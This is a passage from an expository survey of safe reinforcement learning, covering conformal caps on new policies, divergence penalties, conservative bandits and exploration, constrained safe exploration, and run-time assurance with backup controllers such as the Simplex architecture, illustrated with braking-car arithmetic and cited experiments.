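Rescaling takes only simple arithmetic when there are three actions, but a program that designs proteins would have to add up the probabilities of far too many sequences to list. *Rejection sampling* avoids this sum. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1,\, \beta\mu/\pi)$; otherwise it draws again. In the three-action example with $\beta = 2$, it always accepts either kind of braking but accepts coasting only a quarter of the time. The accepted actions follow the capped policy exactly.

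It can also draw from the safe policy and accept with probability $\min(1,\, \pi/(\beta\mu))$. In the example, 70% of draws from the new policy are accepted on average, compared with 35% from the safe one. In general, the new policy is the more efficient source when $\beta$ is above 1, and the safe policy is more efficient when $\beta$ is below 1. Changing the tolerance requires a new search for $\beta$ but no retraining.

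### What the guarantee requires

The cap depends on the records, so a different sample would give a different cap. The guarantee is therefore weaker when a single record can change the result a lot. Prinster and colleagues prove that, for capped policies,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and an average change of 2%, the expected loss is at most 11.8%. In the braking example, one more violation among the ten coasting records would lower the cap from 3.4 to 2.6, so the bound could be loose when bold actions are rare in the records.

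*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion, that the guarantee depends on how stable the chosen setting is. It covers settings that change the loss directly, which may require assuming that the loss changes smoothly with the setting. That assumption can be hard to check in an unfamiliar environment. In policy control, $\beta$ changes only how often the controller takes each action. Prinster and colleagues prove the smoothness they need from the formula for the capped policy, under which doubling $\beta$ can at most double or halve the probability of any action.

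The guarantee also requires that the safe policy's true risk is at most $\alpha$, that losses have an upper limit, and that the program can calculate each policy's action probabilities. The distribution of situations the controller meets must not change.

After the first round of deployment, the records come from several policies, each dependent on earlier records. The exact weights then involve every order in which the cases could have occurred, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders for 20 cases. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate $w_{\max}$ from a sample of actions, which can miss the largest value. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so only experiments support the practical version.

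### Choosing data and designing sequences

In the first set of experiments, a program chose which records to learn from in data on a robot arm (8,192 records), the noise of aircraft wings (1,503) and Americans' use of medical care (33,005). It started with 48 typical records and added ten more, one at a time, preferring those for which its predictions were most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records more likely to count as violations, so this preference led the program towards violations.

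With a tolerance of 20%, the capped policy kept the violation rate at the intended level on all three datasets while the program's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without a cap, perhaps partly because the records that counted as violations had noisier labels, so avoiding them also meant learning from better data. At the start, only about ten of the 48 records were available for choosing the cap. With equal weights, the allowance for the unseen case would have been about 9%, nearly half the tolerance.

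The other task imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters had to write sequences of 32 symbols that contained four hidden patterns. Any sequence with a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols was infeasible, like a protein that cells cannot produce. The safe policy learned from about 100,000 sequences found by a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by random mutation and selection. The model then trained for 20 more rounds on comparisons between better and worse sequences.

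Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose to nearly 80%. The cap limited this share, and with tolerances above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than without one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. A tolerance of 60% may be reasonable when a failure wastes one computer evaluation, but not when it causes a collision. Prinster and colleagues chose this training method because it was known to produce many infeasible sequences, which also left more room for improvement.

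The medical question-answering test applies the paper's extended version of conformal risk control to a fixed set of answers from a language model, so it does not involve policy control. A program removes claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. This loss can rise as the threshold rises, because the program may remove a true claim and keep a false one. The method kept the average share of false claims within each tolerance tested, from 0.5% to 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as two alternative methods.

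### Risk on average

As with the earlier limits on averages, a controller can meet the tolerance and still cause a violation on every icy road if icy roads are rare enough. The guarantee also averages over the records that the safe policy might have produced, so an unlucky sample can lead to a policy whose risk exceeds $\alpha$.

The guarantee for safe policy improvement instead limits how often such unlucky samples occur, as do *Seldonian algorithms*, which return a policy only when the data show with high confidence that it meets the user's constraints. Prinster and colleagues note that these stricter guarantees usually require more cautious policies. A cap can also reduce the risk of a policy that someone else has trained, which a Seldonian algorithm can't do.

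Reweighting corrects for the change of policy but not for changes in the world. If all the records come from dry roads and it begins to snow, the guarantee for the chosen cap no longer holds. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and choosing the cap again when they occur.

A controller that acts many times in a row poses a further difficulty. Coasting now changes the car's speed and position at its next decision, so the new policy leads to different states from the safe one. Treating a whole trip as a single action solves this in principle, but the trip's likelihood ratio is then the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the safe one to take each of 100 actions, the trip's ratio is about 14,000. A few trips would then dominate the estimate, and the allowance for the unseen case could be very large.

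### Fixed penalties on divergence

The more common way to keep a new policy close to a reference is to subtract a penalty from its expected reward:

$$J(\pi) - \eta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \mu), \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}.$$

$D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the policies are identical, and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. With many states, the penalty uses the average divergence over them. Other methods set a limit on the divergence instead.

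The divergence measures how much the probabilities change, but not whether the change is dangerous. In the braking example, moving 20 percentage points from full to gentle braking gives a divergence of about 0.096. Moving 12 points from full braking to coasting gives almost the same divergence, about 0.099. At the recorded violation rates, the first change raises the risk from 2% to 2.4%, and the second raises it to 5.6%. An engineer who wants a risk of at most 5% therefore can't calculate the right $\eta$ from the formula. Engineers usually try several values and measure the risk of each resulting policy, which may mean running unsafe policies.

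Prinster and colleagues tested a related tuning problem with a standard program for constrained optimisation, which searched a two-dimensional area for the highest value while learning which parts were forbidden. Its violation rate exceeded the 40% tolerance at all three settings they tried for how randomly it searched. Adding the cap brought the rate well below 40% at each setting, and the program found similar or slightly better values. The two approaches can also be combined by capping a new policy that was trained with a divergence penalty.

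### Rare, severe losses

The cap can account for severity because the loss can take values other than 0 and 1. But the allowance grows with the largest possible loss, $B$. If $B$ is 100 and the tolerated average is 0.1, the safe policy needs at least 999 records to pass, even if none of them contains a loss. Because the method controls the average loss, many harmless cases can still offset one disaster.

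*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem during training. Suppose the average cost of a trip may be at most 25. A policy with no cost on 99 trips and a cost of 2,000 on the hundredth averages 20, so it passes. SteinGate instead compares the whole distribution of trip costs with a *reference distribution* that describes acceptable behaviour. The designer specifies this distribution directly, so the method does not need a safe policy.

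The program divides each trip's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. The reference sets the share of trips that should cost nothing, the share that may reach the limit, and how the costs in between should be distributed. If it requires at least 50% zero-cost trips and at most 1% at the limit, a policy with 60% and 3% has a discrepancy of 0.02 from these two shares, because extra zero-cost trips do not compensate for extra violations. For the costs in between, the program uses the *kernelised Stein discrepancy*, which measures how poorly a sample fits a given distribution. This measure doesn't require a formula for the policy's own cost distribution or a separate model of rare events.

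If $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the total discrepancy, the program calculates

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h(C)] + k\,D_{\text{ref}},$$

where $h$ is a function that emphasises high costs $C$, and $k$ sets how heavily deviations count. While $U$ is within a chosen limit, training increases the reward. When $U$ exceeds the limit, training ignores the reward and only reduces costs. A Lagrangian method, by contrast, mixes the two goals in every update, so a large reward can outweigh the penalty. Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the risk within the limit with high probability if the policy changes little and $k$ is large enough.

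They tested SteinGate on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, using 10 million training steps and six random seeds. One competitor, CPO, limits average cost, and another, EVO, fits a statistical model to extreme costs. The table shows the share of trips within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average reward on those trips:

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
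| Point robot, reaching goals | 25.8%, 19.21 | 98.8%, 3.68 | 98.7%, 9.77 |
| Point robot, circling | 77.5%, 47.16 | 99.0%, 44.27 | 99.2%, 46.15 |
| Car, reaching goals | 25.7%, 22.86 | 99.7%, 3.23 | 99.8%, 12.65 |
| Car, circling | 57.8%, 18.24 | 99.5%, 15.64 | 99.7%, 16.77 |

SteinGate stayed within the limit about as often as EVO and earned more reward on every task. Chemingui and colleagues write that it also consistently earned more than two methods that track the remaining cost budget, but their figures support this only for circling. On the goal tasks, both methods earned more than SteinGate on the trips that met the limit, although only 56% to 86% of their trips did.

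SteinGate counts every cost above the limit as 1, so a trip at twice the limit counts the same as one at a hundred times the limit. Its certificate therefore restricts how often violations happen, but not how severe they are. A reference that allows 1% of trips to reach the limit would not penalize the 2,000-point trip in the example.

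## Exploring without falling far below the baseline

Records of a baseline cannot show what happens after actions the baseline never takes. To find out, a controller has to try them in the real system, where a bad trial does damage. *Conservative exploration* limits the damage by requiring the learner to keep its performance above a set fraction of the baseline's while it learns.

The simplest case is a *bandit problem*. In each round, the learner chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. There are no states, so a choice doesn't affect later rounds. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

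### A budget for trying new actions

Let $r_0$ be the baseline action's average reward, $r(a_s)$ the average reward of the action chosen in round $s$, and $\alpha$ the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. The *budget* after $t$ rounds is

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} r(a_s) - (1-\alpha)\,r_0\,t,$$

and it must never be negative. Each round with the baseline adds $\alpha r_0$ to the budget. A new action reduces the budget if its average reward is below $(1-\alpha)r_0$.

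The learner doesn't know the new actions' averages, so Wu and colleagues use this rule in each round:

1. For each action, calculate a range that very probably contains its average reward.
2. Take the action with the highest upper end as the candidate. This is the standard *upper confidence bound* rule, which favours actions that have done well or that the learner has rarely tried.
3. Calculate the budget that would remain after playing the candidate, valuing every new action, past and present, at the lower end of its range.
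4. Play the candidate if this figure is zero or more. Otherwise play the baseline.

Suppose a factory makes 10 units an hour with its current setting and can accept a loss of 20%, so its output must average at least 8 units an hour. Engineers want to test two new settings, A and B, which might produce nothing at all. The first ten hours could go as follows:

| Hour | Candidate | Budget if tried | Setting used | Guaranteed budget afterwards |
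|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −8 | Current | 2 |
| 2 | A | −6 | Current | 4 |
| 3 | A | −4 | Current | 6 |
| 4 | A | −2 | Current | 8 |
| 5 | A | 0 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | −5 | Current | 5 |
| 7 | B | −3 | Current | 7 |
| 8 | B | −1 | Current | 9 |
| 9 | B | 1 | B | 7 |
| 10 | B | 5 | B | 7 |

After four hours, the factory has saved enough to cover an hour with no output, so it tries A. We assume the result raises A's lower bound from 0 to 3, so the trial used at most 5 units of budget. B's lower bound rises higher, to 6 after one trial and 7 after two, and the new bound applies to both trials.

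Real lower bounds rise much more slowly. Suppose average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With two new actions, 95% confidence and the simpler of the paper's two confidence formulas, an action with an average reward of 0.5 typically needs about 150 trials before its lower bound rises above zero. The budget is also calculated from average rewards, so a run of bad luck can still push the factory's actual output below the limit.

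### The extra cost of caution

*Regret* is the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. For $K$ new actions and $n$ rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their rule never breaks the limit and its regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha r_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is the usual cost of learning, which an unrestricted learner also pays. The second is the extra cost of caution, from rounds in which the learner plays the baseline to rebuild its budget. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the second term, but over a long run the first term dominates.

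A cruder method plays the baseline until the budget can cover the worst possible losses of the whole run, and only then starts learning. This multiplies the usual regret by $1/(\alpha r_0)$, a factor of 20 when the baseline averages 0.5 and the tolerated loss is 10%. Wu and colleagues prove that every algorithm must sometimes incur extra regret of the order of $K/(\alpha r_0)$, even if the limit applies only to the final total.

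In the simulations, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one new action 0.6, and three others 0.4. A learner whose total reward may fall at most 10% below the baseline's must play the baseline nine times before first trying a new action. Over long runs, this learner's average regret was nearly as low as an unrestricted learner's.

Under a percentage limit, the total loss allowed grows over time. After a million rounds, a 10% limit permits a loss equal to 100,000 rounds of the baseline's reward. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm whose expected total loss relative to the baseline grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner. It doubles the learner's share when the estimated advantage over the baseline is large enough, and restarts with a smaller share when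 the learner does badly.

This protection holds on average over possible runs, whereas the budget rule holds throughout a single run with high probability. The protection also requires a baseline that uses each component of the available actions at least some of the time. If the actions are routes through a network, every link must lie on some route the baseline uses, but the baseline need not use the best route. Hu and colleagues show that without this condition, such strong protection can make a learner miss almost all the benefit of a better action.

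### When people only compare two options

Some learners never receive a numerical reward. For example, a user shown two search results, or two answers from a language model, may only indicate which is better. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) extends the budget method to such comparisons.

The original test fails here because comparisons show only differences in quality. If every item were better by the same amount, users would make the same choices. The lower bound on the learner's total reward can therefore stay low no matter how much data the learner collects. Deb and colleagues give a case where the original test makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the learner knows the baseline's quality exactly.

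They instead give each item a score $s$, the probability that a user would prefer it to the best item available. The best item scores 1/2, since it would be competing with itself. If the learner shows items $x_i$ and $y_i$ in round $i$ and the baseline item is $b_i$, the limit is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \max\{s(x_i),\, s(y_i)\} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} s(b_i) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Let $c$ be an upper bound on how far the pair's average quality falls short of the best item's. The better item in the pair then scores at least $1/2 - c/4$. Suppose the baseline scores 0.4 and the tolerated loss is 5%, so the learner needs an average of 0.38. A pair with $c = 0.2$ scores at least 0.45 and adds at least 0.07 to the budget. A pair with $c = 1$ may score only 0.25, which would reduce the budget by 0.13. Each round with the baseline adds at least 0.02, so the learner may need seven baseline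 rounds before it can show the second pair.

In those rounds, the algorithm pairs the baseline item with the item whose comparison would be most informative. Any pair that includes the baseline is safe because the limit applies only to the better item. If the algorithm showed the baseline item twice, the learner would learn nothing, because the user's choice would be random.

In simulations with 50 items, a 5% limit and 10,000 rounds, an unrestricted learner's cumulative score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner's score never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unrestricted learner's. Always choosing the baseline item gave 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. In a second set of tests with more complex preferences, the conservative learner again kept to the limit, but its regret was 2.69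 times the unrestricted learner's. Deb and colleagues tuned both algorithms beyond the settings their theorems cover, so the theorems don't guarantee these results.

The limit also allows the second item in every pair to be very poor. Because it applies to the running total, good pairs can make up for a pair in which both items are poor. The researchers leave a limit on each pair to future work.

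### Why states make it harder

In a bandit problem, the baseline always rebuilds the budget, but it may not when actions change the state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that a learner can reach states where recovering good performance is difficult even for the baseline. On the middle road from the first section, for example, switching to full braking 30 metres from the wall is too late.

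States also make the limit harder to define. Garcelon and colleagues consider four versions:

- *Long-run averages.* Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards ignores what happens while the system settles after a change of policy, which may be when the damage occurs.
- *Actual rewards.* No learner can guarantee this limit, because even the best possible policy can have bad luck.
- *Expected rewards over every way the learning could have gone.* The learner experiences only one course of learning, so it can't estimate this average accurately.
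- *Expected rewards of the policies actually chosen.* The learner can check this limit from its own data, so they adopt it.

When the system returns to the same starting state after each *episode*, such as a trip, the last version is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} J(\pi_j) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\mu) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the policy used in episode $j$ and $J$ is now the expected total reward of one episode. This is the bandit budget with policies in place of actions.

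Without resets, their algorithm estimates the lowest reward each new policy could earn and deducts an allowance for the time the system takes to settle. These deductions add up, and the bound on the number of steps under the baseline grows with the square root of the running time. With resets, the bound on the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

The proof for continuous operation also assumes that the system can always get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. This may be reasonable for a warehouse, which can restock after running out, but it fails for a car that can be wrecked beyond repair. In a simulated warehouse with room for six items, the conservative learner stayed within its limit at every setting tested. An unrestricted learner often broke the limit during the first 15,000 steps, especially when the limit was tight.

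### Saving up for one dangerous trip

A limit on the running total lets a learner offset one very bad result with many earlier good ones. Suppose a driving baseline earns 10 points a trip, a crash deducts 100 points, and the learner's total must stay at or above 90% of the baseline's. After 99 trips with the baseline, the learner has 990 points. On the next trip, it could use a policy that earns the usual 10 points but is certain to crash. That trip scores −90, which brings the total to 900, exactly 90% of the baseline's 1,000.

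A limit on each episode prevents this. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires every policy's expected reward to stay above a threshold, here 9 points, however well earlier trips went. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) sets a stricter limit on every step of a bandit problem, where each action's expected reward must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline action's.

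| Version | Requirement with a 10% tolerance | Can savings from earlier trips pay for a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | The policies' expected total so far is at least 90% of the baseline's | Yes |
| Per episode | Each policy's expected reward is at least 90% of the baseline's | No |
| Per step | Each action's expected reward is at least 90% of the baseline action's | No |

When actions affect later states, a per-step limit on immediate reward isn't enough. A car that coasts towards the wall can score well on comfort at every step until braking can no longer stop it in time. The comparison with the baseline has to include the future consequences of each action.

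Without savings, the learner needs another way to explore. Lin and Moothedath start with the baseline action and mix in a small random change. Suppose the baseline earns 10 points, the random part could earn as little as −10, and the mixture must earn at least 9. The random part can then make up at most 5% of the mixture, since $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 9$. This assumes that reward is a linear function of the action. It wouldn't work for a choice such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, where a mixture of the two could hit the obstacle.

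Li and colleagues combine policies in time instead. Their algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first part of an episode and a more promising new policy for the rest. In a three-step episode, suppose the lower bounds on expected reward are as follows:

| Steps under the baseline | Steps under the new policy | Lower bound on expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | none | 9.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 9.4 |
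| 1 | 2 and 3 | 8.4 |
| none | 1, 2 and 3 | 5.0 |

With a threshold of 9, the policy in the second row is safe and the one in the third may not be. They differ only at step 2, so the algorithm follows the new policy at that step with probability 0.4, which gives a lower bound of $0.6 \times 9.4 + 0.4 \times 8.4 = 9$. As data accumulate, the lower bounds rise and the algorithm switches to the new policy at an earlier step. Li and colleagues prove that, over many episodes, the leading term of the regret is the same as without the threshold. In small simulated problems, StepMix never fell below the threshold, while an unrestricted learner did so in early episodes.

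Their other algorithm, EpsMix, randomly picks either the baseline or the new policy before each episode and follows it throughout. With the figures in the table, it could use the new policy in one episode out of six, because $\tfrac56 \times 9.8 + \tfrac16 \times 5 = 9$. The average over this random choice meets the threshold, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected policy may fall below it.

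If the per-episode limit applies to the average over the random choice of policy, a learner may give a 1% probability to the policy that is certain to crash, since $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 90 = 9$. It would then average one crash in 100 trips, the same rate as the learner that saved up. To rule out the dangerous trip, the per-episode limit must apply to the policy that drives, after any random choice.

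Even then, as in safe policy improvement, a policy can crash more often than the baseline and still pass if it earns enough reward on its other trips.

### A separate limit on danger

*Safe exploration* avoids this trade by separately limiting expected harm, such as the number of collisions, as in the constrained Markov decision process of the first section. Points for speed or comfort then can't make up for an extra crash. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), safe exploration differs from other safe reinforcement learning because every intermediate policy must be safe, not just the final one. Stopping a test just before a collision is therefore not enough, because the policy must be able to continue safely.

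To start learning without any violations, the learner needs a policy that it knows is safe by some margin. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that estimates rewards optimistically, to try new policies, and safety costs pessimistically, to avoid dangerous ones.

Suppose the limit is 10 collisions per 1,000 trips and the known policy causes 4. The algorithm uses this policy until its pessimistic estimate of the policy's collision rate falls below 7, halfway between 4 and 10. From then on, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic collision estimate is at most 10. With high probability, no policy it uses has an expected collision rate above the limit.

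When no safe policy is known, Liu and colleagues can only prove that total violations stay below a fixed amount, however long the learning lasts. They calculate this total by adding up how far each episode is above or below the limit. A learner could therefore offset a dangerous episode with earlier safe ones here too, even though the limit concerns safety alone.

The known policy's margin determines how fast the learner can explore. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm that chooses at random between the known policy and a new one before each episode. If $\tau$ is the limit, $c_0$ the known policy's cost and $w$ a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost, the known policy's share is

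$$\frac{w-\tau}{w-c_0}$$

whenever $w$ is above $\tau$. If the new policy might cause 40 collisions per 1,000 trips and the known one causes 4, the known policy drives 83% of the trips. If the known policy causes 9, its share rises to 97%, so the learner tries the new policy on 3% of trips instead of 17%.

Zuo and Stradi improve on this by first looking for a safer baseline. Their algorithm uses the known policy to search, without breaking the limit, for a policy with at least half the largest possible margin. It then uses that policy as the baseline for the rest of the learning. Let $d$ be the original margin, $\rho$ the largest possible one and $T$ the number of episodes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret falls from $\sqrt{T}/d$ to

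$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

With a million episodes, an original margin of 0.01 and a largest margin of 0.05, the first formula gives 100,000 and the second gives 22,000. The researchers also prove that no algorithm that keeps to the limit can have a better dependence on these three quantities, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their limit holds in every episode, but only on average over the random choice, as with EpsMix. In the example, the 3% or 17% of trips under the new policy may be much more dangerous than the limit allows.

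### Growing outward from a safe set

The methods so far rely on counting visits to a limited number of states, which is impractical for a vehicle whose position and speed vary continuously. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a rough model of the vehicle and a known bound on the model's error. Their method requires at least one policy that is safe, with a margin, for every vehicle the bound allows.

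The algorithm randomly draws several possible vehicle models. It counts a policy as safe if the policy's expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It then uses the policy with the highest estimated reward among the safe ones that would visit sufficiently uncertain situations. Each trip narrows the range of possible models, so more policies count as safe. Exploration stops when no safe policy would visit sufficiently uncertain situations.

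Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm uses keeps its expected cost within the true limit. The proof requires sampling enough models that at least one is close to the real vehicle. That number can be large, but far fewer were enough in their tests.

Growing outward limits the guarantee of a nearly optimal result to policies that the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose a car's controller can already pass an obstacle on the left, but passing on the right would be faster. If every gradual change from one route to the other includes a policy that drives into the obstacle, the algorithm may never find the faster route. A looser safety limit can sometimes connect two such regions of safe policies.

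In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within its limit throughout training in all five runs of each task. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit in both. The researchers also tested a small remote-controlled race car that had to steer around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. After initial training on recorded trips, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit in three runs, while the average-model version had higher costs. The theorem doesn't cover the car result, because the car used a set of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the proof. The theorem also limits the expected cost of a trip, not the danger at each moment, and assumes that someone returns the car to a starting position after each trip.

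### Starting from an unsafe baseline

Sometimes the only available baseline breaks the safety limit itself. A company might have recordings of a skilled driver who takes corners too fast. Conservative exploration would require the learner to perform nearly as well as this driver but would not require fewer crashes. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, use such a baseline only as a source of useful behaviour and set the safety limit separately. Their method, SPACE, updates the policy in three steps:

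1. Change the policy slightly to increase its expected reward.
2. If the result is too far from the baseline, move it to the nearest policy within a set distance of the baseline.
3. If the result breaks the safety limit, move it to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit.

If the distance in step 2 were fixed, it could be impossible to satisfy both step 2 and step 3, because every policy close to an unsafe baseline may be unsafe too. SPACE therefore starts with a small distance and increases it whenever the safety cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the last update. The learner copies much of what the driver does well early in training, and later has more freedom to depart from the driver's mistakes.

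Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on two simulated robots with safety limits, two traffic-management tasks with fairness limits, and a driving task with human demonstrations. On average, it had a tenth as many violations as competing methods and earned 40% more reward. Some violations remained because SPACE approximates the reward and the limits with formulas that are accurate only for small changes to the policy. Unlike the methods that start from a known safe policy, SPACE has no guarantee that every policy it tries will be safe.

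## Letting a backup policy take over at run time

The exploration methods above mostly judge a policy by its average cost, so an individual trip can still go badly. Another approach lets the learner propose any action but checks each one before the car carries it out. The car takes the action only if a backup policy could still bring it to safety afterwards; otherwise, the backup policy takes over. This is one kind of shield. Others derive the permitted actions from a formal safety requirement.

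The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets works this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

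### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such systems is the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts:

- An *advanced controller* performs the task. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A *baseline controller* keeps the system safe when it takes over. In the terms used here, it is the backup policy.
- A *decision module* monitors the system and determines which of the two is in control.

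Engineers have to verify only the backup policy and the decision module. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the controller.

The decision module can't simply check whether the next state is safe, because a crash may already be unavoidable from there.

### States from which the backup policy can recover

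Let $\mu$ be the backup policy and $S_0$ a set of safe states that the system never leaves under $\mu$, such as standing still in front of an obstacle. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which $\mu$ reaches $S_0$ within $T$ steps without a constraint violation:

$$\mathcal{R}_T = \{\, s_0 : g(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for } t = 0,\dots,T \text{ and } s_T \in S_0 \text{ when } a_t = \mu(s_t) \,\}.$$

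This set lies inside the backup policy's viability kernel. Membership in the kernel requires safety forever, which no simulation can check directly, but a simulation of $T$ steps is enough because the system can stay in $S_0$ indefinitely.

Suppose the car starts in the recoverable set, and the decision module accepts an action only if the next state is also in the set. If the module rejects the action, the backup policy drives for one step. The next state is still in the set, because the rest of the path to $S_0$ is known to be safe. The car therefore stays in the recoverable set whatever the learner proposes, and never violates the constraint. The proof assumes that the model predicts the car's motion correctly, or that the check covers every motion the model's uncertainty allows.

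*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar argument to drop the requirement that engineers verify the backup controller. At each step, the backup controller proposes a complete plan that starts with the learner's action. The decision module simulates the plan and stores it if it is safe. If a new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last stored plan. As long as the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one. In one of the paper's simulations, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly, but all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart when the system could fall back on stored plans.

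### A braking example

A car is travelling at 10 m/s, 14 metres from an obstacle, and its backup policy brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping takes $10^2/(2\cdot5) = 10$ metres, so the car is in the recoverable set with 4 metres to spare.

The learner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. The car would travel $10\cdot0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot2\cdot0.5^2 = 5.25$ metres and reach 11 m/s. It would then need $11^2/10 = 12.1$ metres to stop but have only 8.75, so the decision module must reject the proposal. If the module let the proposal through, the car would hit the obstacle at about 5.8 m/s even if it braked fully straight afterwards.

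A check for collisions during the half-second alone would have allowed the action. Even holding the speed at 10 m/s is too risky, because the car would travel 5 metres in the half-second and need 10 more to stop. The learner's action passes only if it slows the car at 0.9 m/s² or more.

If the learner keeps proposing the same acceleration, and the decision module checks it every half-second, the approach goes like this:

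| Time | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed if the car accelerates first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14.0 m | 10 m/s | 17.4 m | Brake |
| 0.5 s | 9.6 m | 7.5 m/s | 11.2 m | Brake |
| 1 s | 6.5 m | 5 m/s | 6.4 m | Accelerate |
| 1.5 s | 3.8 m | 6 m/s | 8.2 m | Brake |
| 2 s | 1.4 m | 3.5 m/s | 4.0 m | Brake |
| 2.5 s | 0.25 m | 1 m/s | 1.2 m | Brake |

The car stays safe throughout and stops 15 centimetres from the obstacle, but the switching back and forth gives the passengers an unpleasant ride. Hobbs and colleagues call this switching *chatter* and warn that it can also wear out machinery. A *latched* system reduces chatter by leaving the backup policy in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

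### Three filters with the same backup policy

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three methods that use a backup policy in different ways.

*Model predictive shielding* simulates the learner for one control interval and the backup policy after that. If the combined path is safe and ends in $S_0$, the learner drives for that interval; otherwise, the backup policy drives. The braking example uses this rule.

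*gatekeeper* tries many switching times, up to a chosen horizon, and picks the latest one from which the backup policy can still recover. Suppose the backup policy pulls over to the right, and a lorry is on that side. The car would hit the lorry if it pulled over half a second from now, so model predictive shielding rejects the learner's plan to drive straight. *gatekeeper* accepts the plan if the car will be past the lorry in three seconds and can pull over then. For those three seconds, safety depends on the learner driving as the simulation predicted.

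*Backup control barrier functions* adjust the learner's action instead of replacing it. Let $m$ be the smallest safety margin along the path the backup policy would take. In the simplest form, the method requires

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \ge -k\,m,$$

so the margin may shrink only slowly when it is small and never drops below zero. The method then applies the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal.

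In the braking example the margin is 4 metres, and at acceleration $a$ it shrinks by $10 + 2a$ metres per second. With $k = 1$ per second, the condition becomes $10 + 2a \le 4$, so the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. The full method applies a similar condition at many points along the predicted path, which raises the required braking to about 3.7 m/s². Model predictive shielding would brake at the full 5 m/s².

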